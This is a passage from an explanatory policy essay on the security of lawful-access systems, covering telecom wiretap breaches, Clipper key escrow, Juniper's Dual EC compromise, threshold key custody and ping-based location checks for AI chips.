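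At the December briefing, officials could not say for certain that the hackers had left the networks, because investigators still did not know how far the intrusion went. In February 2026, a senior FBI cyber official said that threats from the group were "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

### The regulator's response and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It said companies were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and limits on what each employee could access. It added that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty.

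The FCC wanted these precautions throughout each company, not just around the switches. It reasoned that an intruder could start in an office computer system, a customer website or a supplier's equipment and work towards the wiretap system. That reasoning fits what the FBI official had said about the two companies a month earlier.

Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025, under new leadership, it did. The FCC held that the ruling had been unlawful, mainly because Section 105 refers only to interceptions within a company's "switching premises", not to the rest of its network. It added that it could not enforce the law directly without adopting detailed rules. It also called the ruling ineffective and said cooperation was working better. Companies had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to what and share more information about threats.

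Anna Gomez, the only commissioner to dissent, argued that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to deal with such weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the reversal was a rule that the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (*Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The GAO did not address whether the FCC had read CALEA correctly.

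The FCC's narrower reading may well be legally right, since the law explicitly mentions switching premises, but the first ruling made more technical sense. A wiretap system is only as safe as the network around it, so a law that requires companies to build the system is incomplete unless it also requires them to secure the network. A chip mandate could avoid this problem by including security requirements that cover every computer from which an intruder could reach the checking system.

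### The FBI's own surveillance network

CALEA deals with the phone company's end of a wiretap, but the agency also needs systems to receive and store what the company sends. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its systems for doing this.

The breached FBI system was unclassified. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* reports that it stored data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a phone communicates with but not what anyone says. The breach probably revealed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* reports, from a notice to Congress, that the system also held personal information about the subjects of active investigations.

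The Record's *FBI investigating 'suspicious activities' on agency network following February incident* identifies the wider network as the Digital Collection System Network, which is connected to the FBI's wiretaps and other collection tools, while a source told CNN's Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues that the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants. According to people familiar with the notice, the specific loss the FBI had identified was of phone numbers. The descriptions of the network do not mean that the intruders also obtained recordings or warrants.

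The FBI told Congress that the intruders got past its security controls by using the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The FBI later confirmed that the access came "through a third party". It did not name the vendor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vendor had a role in surveillance or only supplied a connection.

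The Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident" under the federal information security law, a finding that requires the government to notify Congress. According to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), the FBI opened a criminal investigation and moved to strengthen its defences. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

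Even without recorded calls, a list of monitored phone numbers shows whom the FBI is interested in, and the records attached to it show whom those people talk to. John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign intelligence service could learn from such data whom to "cut ties with, or bring back". Salt Typhoon could have gained much the same benefit from the phone companies' lists.

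Government agencies have remained a target. In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing FBI staff data that shows which employees work on electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*, 2026). In November the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database (SecurityWeek, *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*, 2026). In December the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent breaches of American agencies (cited in Deccan Chronicle, *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI*, 2026). Nobody has publicly tied these incidents to the February breach, but they make it hard to assume that a government will keep a sensitive register safe.

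### Complexity or poor security?

Opponents of built-in access often cite these cases as proof that it cannot be made safe. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote after the first reports about Salt Typhoon that hostile states "systematically target and successfully exploit" wiretap systems. John Ackerly, a former White House technology official who now runs a data security company, responded to the same news by asking for clearer and tighter security standards for the access points, but did not call for their removal. Nextgov/FCW quoted both men.

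The American telephone breaches support Ackerly on how the intruders got in. Unfixed flaws, default passwords and missing logs would have been dangerous even in a network with no wiretap function. Phone companies keep call records for purposes such as billing, so hackers could have stolen those in any case. Even the names of some wiretap targets would have been at risk, because phone companies were carrying out court-ordered wiretaps long before CALEA.

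Green's argument about what the intruders found is stronger. CALEA ensured that every company with weak passwords also had a system for intercepting calls and a record of whose calls the government wanted, though it did not create the weak passwords. A mandate applies to careless companies as well as careful ones, so its designers should assume the level of security that companies actually maintain. In this case, that level was low enough for the government to remind companies about default passwords.

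The FBI breach is weaker evidence for the complexity objection, because an agency that conducts surveillance has to store the results somewhere, however it obtains them. At most, the breach shows that every outside connection adds another organisation whose mistakes matter. Athens is therefore the best evidence for the objection. The intruders there used code that the owner did not need, in a system too intricate for its operators to notice the change. Better security might have kept them out, but removing the unused code would have helped even if they had got in.

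### What a chip-checking system would share

A system for checking AI chips would need a central register of which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. This register would be less sensitive than a wiretap list in one important way, because the owners already know where their chips are and would know that the government was checking. A list of chips that the agency suspected had been smuggled would be more dangerous. A smuggler who saw it could move the chips before inspectors arrived, just as a spy service that saw a wiretap list could withdraw an agent. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping its suspicions on a separate system that the suppliers and staff who run the routine checks can't access.

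The privileged software would resemble the phone companies' more closely for some features than for others. A location check sends back a signed reply and doesn't need to copy the owner's data, so an intruder who misused it would get a signature and a rough position. The parallel with Athens is much closer if a manufacturer installs a more powerful function in every chip and leaves it switched off for most customers. One version of the firmware would be cheaper to maintain than two, so a buyer in Ohio could end up with an off-switch meant for exported chips and, like Vodafone, might not think to guard it.

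Chips have one advantage over the switches in Athens. An H100 checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it, so an intruder would need a stolen signing key or a flaw in the checking process to run altered firmware. Vodafone's technicians relied on the switch's own software to report changes, and the intruders had apparently altered what it reported.

Secrecy is the wiretap feature that a chip check could most easily do without. A wiretap fails if its target finds out, but a location check works even when the owner can see every request. The owner could record each request and compare the record with the agency's list of requests sent. This would be a version of Ericsson's audit in which different parties hold the two lists. A request that the agency could not account for would suggest that somebody else was using the function. The owner's record would have to be on a separate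 computer, as Prevelakis and Spinellis recommended for phone networks, because an intruder who controlled the chip could alter the chip's own records. Legislators might still want to keep the checks secret to catch smugglers off guard, but honest owners would then lose their means of noticing misuse.

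## Who holds the keys

An owner who logs every request can notice one the agency never sent, but by then somebody else may already have the agency's key. That risk depends on key custody: who holds a cryptographic key, how they guard it, and who can compel them to use it. In 1993 the US government tried to make custody safe by splitting each key between two agencies.

### Clipper and its two escrow agencies

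In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for its encryption, called the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Other companies also had an incentive to use Clipper, because American law treated encryption as a munition and restricted its export, and the government promised to let them export products that contained the chip.

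Clipper relied on key escrow, which means storing a copy of a decryption key with a third party so that authorities can obtain it. It worked as follows:

1. Every chip had a serial number and its own secret unit key. Two escrow agencies each held one share of that key. To rebuild it, somebody had to compare the shares bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. One share alone revealed nothing.
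2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary 80-bit session key to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip sent the other a 128-bit access field. The field held the session key, encrypted with the sender's unit key, plus the sender's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key that all compatible chips shared.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt anything if the test failed.
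5. Police who had recorded the call used the family key to read the serial number. They gave the number to both agencies, combined the two shares, and used the unit key to recover the session key and then the conversation.

A burglar or a corrupt clerk at one agency therefore couldn't decrypt any calls. But the split protected a unit key only until the police combined the shares. The key belonged to the device, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every other call the device made without going back to either agency. Someone who stole the family key could tell which devices were talking on any line they tapped, but not what anyone said.

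Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found the best-known flaw in 1994. The NSA had given him samples of Tessera, a computer card with a later version of the chip, and he used them to study how the system forced people to send a genuine access field. The receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key, because it did not have the sender's unit key. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which a random field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A user could try random fields on their own chip until one passed, then send it. The other device would accept the field, but police who intercepted the call would recover a useless key.

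Like Clipper's other known weaknesses, this one hampered the police without exposing users' conversations. A chip mandate could fail in the same way if, for example, smugglers found a way to fake location replies without affecting anyone else's chips.

### Why key escrow failed

In a 2018 *Wired* article that Columbia Engineering reprinted, the journalist Steven Levy wrote that Blaze's discovery killed Clipper. Blaze thinks it may have hastened the end, but that escrow would probably have failed anyway. A growing database of keys was an attractive target, and Clipper needed special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing.

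Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, asked eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials and industry lobbyists, what had decided it. None named the flaw Blaze found. Most pointed to the technology companies' warning that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the US government could obtain. After 25 years they may have misjudged what mattered, and some had reputations to defend, but the dates support their account. The government was still pursuing escrow in 1997, three years after the *New York Times* reported the flaw.

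The government had already proposed in July 1996 that trusted private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still declined to support escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that a company might have kept the keys for products sold in Turkey inside Turkey, under the authority of Turkish courts. He said that nobody wanted to try this, and that nobody looked closely at the industry's claim that escrow would ruin sales.

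Foreign buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than Clipper's customers had, so they may put up with American-held keys for longer. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, advises caution about using encryption policy as a model for AI.

### The replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls

An intruder who can make a device trust a different key does not need to steal the original. This happened to Juniper Networks, an American company whose NetScreen firewalls protect connections between offices. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the events from dozens of versions of the firewalls' software.

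A firewall needs random numbers to make temporary encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2008 Juniper adopted a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

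The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it takes its output from one coordinate of the point *s*Q, and its next secret number from the same coordinate of *s*P. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. They can multiply the output point by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

This gives them the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute every later output. Juniper's devices sent out 30 of the 32 bytes that describe *s*Q, which left an attacker only 65,536 possibilities to try. The method does not work without *d*. Q therefore acted as a public key and *d* as the matching private key, whether or not anyone at Juniper intended that.

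The NSA chose the value of Q in the official standard. Nobody outside the agency has worked out how, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2015), although documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly suggest that the NSA chose it so that it would know *d*. Juniper used its own Q and has never explained where it came from. Someone may have known the matching *d*, but this remains a suspicion.

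In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another value. Juniper unknowingly included the new Q in its official releases until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code. Anyone who knew the original *d* lost their access in 2012, and the intruder presumably gained it. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that such a swap works. They bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose *d* they knew, and decrypted three differently configured connections using only the recorded traffic of each.

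The intruder had to change very little because, as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers had made the other necessary alterations in 2008. They had lengthened a random value that the devices sent out, which gave an attacker enough of the generator's output to exploit. They had also made a programming mistake that disabled a second generator meant to scramble the output of the first. If the intruder had needed to make all these alterations, somebody might have noticed. Testing could not reveal the new Q, because the numbers looked as random as before.

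An AI chip also has to store the public keys it uses to check signatures. Anyone who replaced a licence issuer's key with their own could issue licences that the chip would accept. The H100's signature check would not necessarily prevent this, because an intruder could alter the firmware's source code before the maker signs it, and the altered firmware would then carry a genuine signature. Makers could reduce this risk by publishing the public keys that each firmware version should contain, so that owners and researchers could compare them with the keys on the chip.

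### Ray Ozzie's argument and the replies

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, began presenting a new escrow scheme in 2016, and *Wired* made it widely known in 2018. He observed that phone makers already guard the signing keys for their software updates, and that the theft of those keys could endanger billions of people. He argued that if companies can protect those keys, they can also protect one that unlocks phones for the police.

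In his scheme, called Clear, each phone encrypts its own unlocking code with the maker's public key. Police who have the phone and a court order can copy the encrypted code from the screen and send it to the maker. A few trusted employees decrypt it in a vault, using a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine designed to use a secret key without letting anyone copy it. When the police enter the decrypted code, the phone opens and permanently disables itself, so that nobody can alter its contents or return it to the owner without revealing that it was opened.

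*Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) made the same objection as the National Academies, that staff would use an unlocking key far more often than an update key. Each time, they would have to confirm that the request came from one of about 15,000 American police agencies. In *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*, Bellovin added that companies know in advance when they will sign updates, so they can take precautions that would be impractical to repeat many times a day. He also warned of "routinization", the carelessness that comes with repeating a task.

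Errata Security's *No, Ray Ozzie hasn't solved crypto backdoors* (2018) describes a scenario with thousands of requests a day from 100,000 agencies worldwide. That looks high compared with the thousands a year that Bellovin and colleagues expected, but the objection holds even at the lower rate.

The Cato Institute added that an update key is harder to misuse in secret than a decryption key. Someone who steals an update key has to put malicious software on a device, where an expert may find it, and the company can then revoke the key. Decrypting stolen data leaves nothing on the victim's device, so a thief can do it repeatedly.

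Ozzie answered that companies already handle keys on a large scale, citing Apple's system for verifying thousands of app developers. This answers the complaint about volume reasonably well, but it answers the complaint about secrecy less well, because a developer's app is public and Apple can withdraw it.

Clear also had a flaw that a criminal could exploit without taking the maker's key from its vault. At a meeting at Columbia University, the cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out that a criminal could copy the encrypted code from a target's phone and make a second, hacked phone display it. The criminal would then arrange for the police to seize the hacked phone and ask the maker to unlock it. The maker would return the target's decrypted code, and the hacked phone would pass it on to the criminal. Ozzie accepted that this was a flaw but thought he could fix it. Similarly, an office that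 issues chip licences could keep its key safe and still approve a shell company set up by smugglers.

Clear did not solve the jurisdiction problem that *Keys Under Doormats* raised. In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) expected many countries to demand unlocking centres on their own territory, which would greatly increase the risk. Ozzie conceded that he had fewer answers to this problem.

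### The keys in and around an AI chip

Some of the keys in the table already exist, and others would exist only if a government required the feature that needs them.

| Key | What a thief could do | How many chips it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity key | Pose as that chip and sign false reports | One |
| A factory's certificate key | Make fake chips pass as genuine | No real chip directly, but any number of fakes |
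| The maker's firmware signing key | Sign firmware that copies data, falsifies reports or stops the chip | Every chip that trusts the key, if the thief can deliver the firmware |
| A licence-issuing key | Permit unauthorised chips to run | Every chip that accepts the key's licences |
| A landmark server's key | Falsify the distance between a chip and the server | The chips that rely on that server |

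**The identity key** is the one a smuggler would most want, because a copy would let an ordinary computer in the declared data centre answer location checks while the chip ran in another country. But each chip has its own key, so the smuggler who bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company would have had to extract 2,400 keys. Gu and colleagues say that only one of the H100's internal processors can read the key, and that opening the packaging to probe inside is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A stolen key could harm customers as well as regulators, because someone renting a machine might send confidential data to an impostor that had passed attestation.

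**Certificate keys** are used to sign the certificates that show a chip's identity key is genuine. Nvidia's documentation for a network switch describes a central root key, a second key at its headquarters and separate keys for its manufacturing facilities. If Nvidia certifies AI chips in a similar way, someone who stole one factory's key could certify fake chips until Nvidia revoked that factory's certificate. Revoking it would also cast doubt on the genuine chips made there.

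**The firmware signing key** gives its holder the most power. The processor that checks firmware signatures starts from permanent memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, so an attacker cannot rewrite its first instructions. A thief with the signing key would still have to deliver the malicious firmware. They could reach one company's chips by breaking into its servers, but reaching every company's chips would probably require breaking into Nvidia's distribution system. Nvidia has built firmware revocation into its recent chip generations, which limits the damage once somebody notices the theft.

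**A licence-issuing key** is more dangerous to lose than to have stolen. A thief could use it to license smuggled chips, which would defeat the export rule without harming anyone else's chips. But if the legitimate holder lost, destroyed or refused to use the key, every chip that depended on it would stop when its licence ran out.

**A landmark server's key** would let a thief make a distant chip appear to be near the landmark, if the checking agency trusted the server's signed measurements. The thief could also make an honest owner's chips appear to be missing. The theft could do more harm if the chips themselves acted on the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could refuse to run unless they confirmed they were near a trusted landmark. A smuggler with that landmark's key could set up an imitation server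 next to the chips to keep them running.

Petrie and colleagues would also add a key that combines several of these powers. They propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second processor that would monitor everything going in and out of the chip. It could block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months. Anyone able to sign that processor's firmware might be able to read data and stop chips across the whole fleet. They want to make the system fully open source so that all sides can inspect it, and to separate the tamper response from the processor so that nobody can trigger that response remotely.

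### What a mandate adds to the maker's key

Nvidia's update key already reaches the whole fleet, so a mandate should be judged by what it adds. But a new key can be unacceptable even if it is no more powerful than the update key, contrary to what Ozzie's argument suggests.

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the update key in a given year. If a mandate creates a second key with the same reach and equally good protection, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If staff use the new key every day and its own risk is 3%, the combined risk is about 4%. A simple location check leaves the risk of losing control of the whole fleet at 1%. It uses the identity keys that chips already have, and a landmark's key cannot change what a chip does. These percentages are invented, but other values would give the same comparison.

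A mandate can add risk without creating a key. If makers have to release new firmware whenever an export rule changes, their staff will use the update key more often and under more time pressure. If the law forbids owners to postpone updates, a malicious update will reach careful owners as quickly as careless ones. Once an agency has a routine channel for asking a maker to sign things, it becomes easier for someone to send an improper request or for the government to order the maker to comply.

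How often the issuer uses a licence key depends on the design. If each of a million chips needed its own licence every 90 days, the issuer would sign about 11,000 licences a day. That would probably require a computer with constant access to the key, making the key much like the unlocking key that Bellovin worried about. If all chips could instead accept one quarterly renewal, staff could hold four scheduled signing sessions a year, as they might for software updates. But a renewal that works for every chip cannot exclude smuggled ones.

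The update key also limits how much security a government can gain by guarding the other keys more carefully. If a chip's firmware contains the public key that identifies valid licences, anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key, as the intruder replaced Juniper's constant. A government could divide the private key that signs licences among five countries, but the chip's maker could still bypass all five with an update that replaces the public key.

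### Three holders out of five

Engineers can divide a signing key so that no single holder can use it. In a three-of-five scheme, producing a signature requires any three of the five holders. The best versions never assemble the whole key in one place, which avoids the problem with Clipper, where the police ended up with a complete unit key.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three of the five shares:

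- Exactly three compromised: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- All five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The multipliers 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which holders fail. The total probability is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder, so sharing makes the theft roughly 43 times less likely.

This result depends heavily on the holders failing independently. If all five use the same signing software, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw in it that exposes every share, the overall risk rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times higher. Adding more holders with the same software would hardly reduce it.

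The equipment for guarding keys has flaws. CalyxOS (2026), a phone software project, recently redesigned its signing process around hardware security modules. Trail of Bits' outside audit of the setup scripts, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), found that the checks after a factory reset were too weak to rule out rogue administrator keys. The auditors rated the problem as medium severity, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it. But if five holders prepared their machines with the same faulty script, one mistake could affect all five. Using different suppliers and separately written software would reduce this risk, but there would be more code to maintain.

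Holders who answer to the same government are no more independent. If there is a 5% chance that the government gives all five an improper order and they obey, the risk goes back up to just over 5%. Clipper had this weakness, because both of its escrow agencies would have been part of the US government. Splitting each key between them protected people against a thief or a dishonest employee, but an administration that wanted to misuse the system could have ordered both agencies to cooperate. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could set the rules for their chips, which would be a safeguard as long as no single country could dictate the votes of three members.

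Sharing also affects availability, meaning whether enough holders can sign when a signature is needed. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of compromise and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable at any given moment:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few holders can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 19% |
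| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign is more secure than relying on one holder, and also more available, because two holders can be away without stopping the work. Stricter arrangements gain security but reduce availability. Even three of five is slower than a single holder, since three organisations have to check each request before it is signed, even for an urgent security fix. If three holders lose their shares and have no backups, the remaining two can never sign again.

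If the key holders are countries, deliberate refusal matters more than failure to reach them. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can block a signature. If an off-switch needs a signature to work, blocking it leaves the chips running, so requiring more holders to agree protects the chips' owners. A licence instead stops the chips unless the holders sign each renewal. Three countries could therefore shut down every chip that depends on the licence by refusing to sign, and requiring a fourth signature would let just two do so.

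## Checking where a chip is by timing a signal

A location check needs no licence-issuing key, so no group of countries has to share one. The chip signs a reply with its existing identity key, and a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) times how long the reply takes. Researchers call this ping-based location verification, after the short "ping" messages that computers exchange to test a connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), judged timing the most promising way to check where chips are.

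A check has five steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. Software on the machine that houses the chip passes the number to the chip, which signs it.
3. The signed reply travels back, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, as in any attestation.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance and compares that with the place where the chip should be.

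The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling to the chip and back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

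Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, and it answers a server there in 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,200 km from the server. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. A reply after 25 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 3,750 km, which includes Shenzhen and most of southern China. To rule out mainland China, the reply must reach the Singapore server within about 13 milliseconds.

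In practice, the signal takes longer because light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. A verifier who assumed fibre speed could tighten the two limits to 800 km and 2,500 km, but unlike limits based on the full speed of light, these would depend on a guess about the signal's route.

### What a delay can prove

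Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A congested network or an indirect cable route adds time, and an owner could delay a reply on purpose. Nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows, because the chip cannot sign the number before receiving it and the signal cannot travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is close, but a slow one is only weak evidence of where it is.

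For the same reason, the verifier can repeat the check and keep only the fastest reply. If a chip answers the Singapore server in 25, 19, 31 and 11 milliseconds, the 11-millisecond reply means the chip is at most 1,650 km away, so it passes.

Routing pings through other networks does not help an owner defeat a timed location check, because a detour only adds delay. Hoefer (2025) objected in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could easily reroute pings this way, which would defeat a check that relied on internet addresses.

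According to IAPS, showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier than finding a chip without knowing where to look. The first task takes one fast reply to a server that is close enough, and IAPS thought this capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The second would require the verifier to draw conclusions from slow replies as well. The method is therefore more useful to an owner who wants to prove a true claim about a chip's location than to an agency searching for a missing chip.

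A smuggled chip will usually not respond. A missing response is informative only if somebody keeps a register of the chips that should respond. With a register, an agency can follow up on chips that have stopped responding or whose usual response time has suddenly changed. Some of these will be false alarms, since changing a data centre's internet connection can also change the response time.

It is harder to confirm which country a chip is in when its data centre is near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to sign and return its reply to a nearby server in less than a millisecond to show that it is not in China. The CAIS Action Fund puts the method's precision at about 50 miles (80 km), which would require a reply in roughly half a millisecond if it is meant as a strict limit. IAPS gives a range from 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the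 circumstances. The Fund's figure is possible but optimistic, although an export check seldom needs that precision.

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within 3 to 100 metres, but the signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and IAPS says faking them costs as little as $200. Capable smugglers, especially governments, may also find ways to defeat a timing check, so IAPS expects it to deter most smugglers but not all.

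### The prototype, the costs and the CSET study

Transformer reports that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chip, using Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. This suggests that an agency could rent landmarks instead of building them. But a demonstration cannot show how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check across hundreds of data centres with different networks.

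IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. The two estimates may assume different coverage, and neither appears to include the cost of investigating chips that fail the location check. The CAIS Action Fund values the chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, so even the highest annual cost is about 0.25% of the lower figure.

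IAPS estimates that the software might take as little as six months to introduce. Critics' objection that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years applies only if the check needs new hardware.

The most thorough comparison of methods is the September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Feldgoise described it in an interview with Tavenner. They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which included satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

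They then simulated more than ten million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections detected no more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. Because this result held in every scenario, it is unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption, though all the scenarios share the same underlying model.

Feldgoise also said that pings have "serious limitations". A failed check gives the authorities a lead that somebody still has to investigate. Checks also raise smugglers' costs, but he called the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable". The CSET study recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, at first accept any method that meets the four criteria.

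### Pings and physical inspections

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, IAPS, 2026) points out that a ping reaches a chip only when the chip is running and connected, so it reveals little during shipping and storage. An inspector can still count chips that are switched off or in their boxes. American authorities have sometimes secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

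Inspections have the opposite weakness. They are rare, so the smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre only had to keep them there until the inspectors left. A weekly ping would have shown that the chips had stopped responding.

Avellar describes site visits as effective but labour-intensive, and best kept for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner can stage them or generate the footage with AI. She suggests checking timing first and sending an inspector when something looks wrong. This makes sense because a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, and an inspector can check on site.

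Inspections also have a security advantage, because they add no code or key to any chip and a dishonest inspector can compromise only the sites they visit. But an inspection may reveal far more about the owner's business than a landmark server could.

### What Nvidia says it can do

Chip companies have disputed whether the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies that profit from chip sales, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

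Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private, and had responded to talk of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster has worked as a physicist and designed computer chips, so he can judge a technical answer better than most lawmakers. But he has a bill to promote, he said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In December, MIT Technology Review wrote that Nvidia had privately confirmed it could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Acknowledges Chip Smuggling to China as Lawmakers Press for Probe* (2026), which is too strong a claim to base on one lawmaker's recollection.

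Nvidia's own product is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. ARY News' *Nvidia testing location-tracking software to curb AI chip smuggling* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the software could also use communication delays between servers to work out which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to use it, and it would first support Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the software could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket".

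Nvidia changed course within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in early November that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and open source and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

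The timing suggests political pressure. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress for 11 hours and admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products, so it is hard for its trade association to keep calling location checks infeasible. Calling them "untested" is still partly fair. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia have a strong reason to run the software properly, so their use of it wouldn't show whether the checks work against smugglers, who have no such reason.

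### Is a location check a backdoor?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and the CAIS Action Fund disagree on almost every point. Each is right about some things, but neither is neutral. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has long opposed encryption backdoors, and its website also carries submissions from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for the Chip Security Act.

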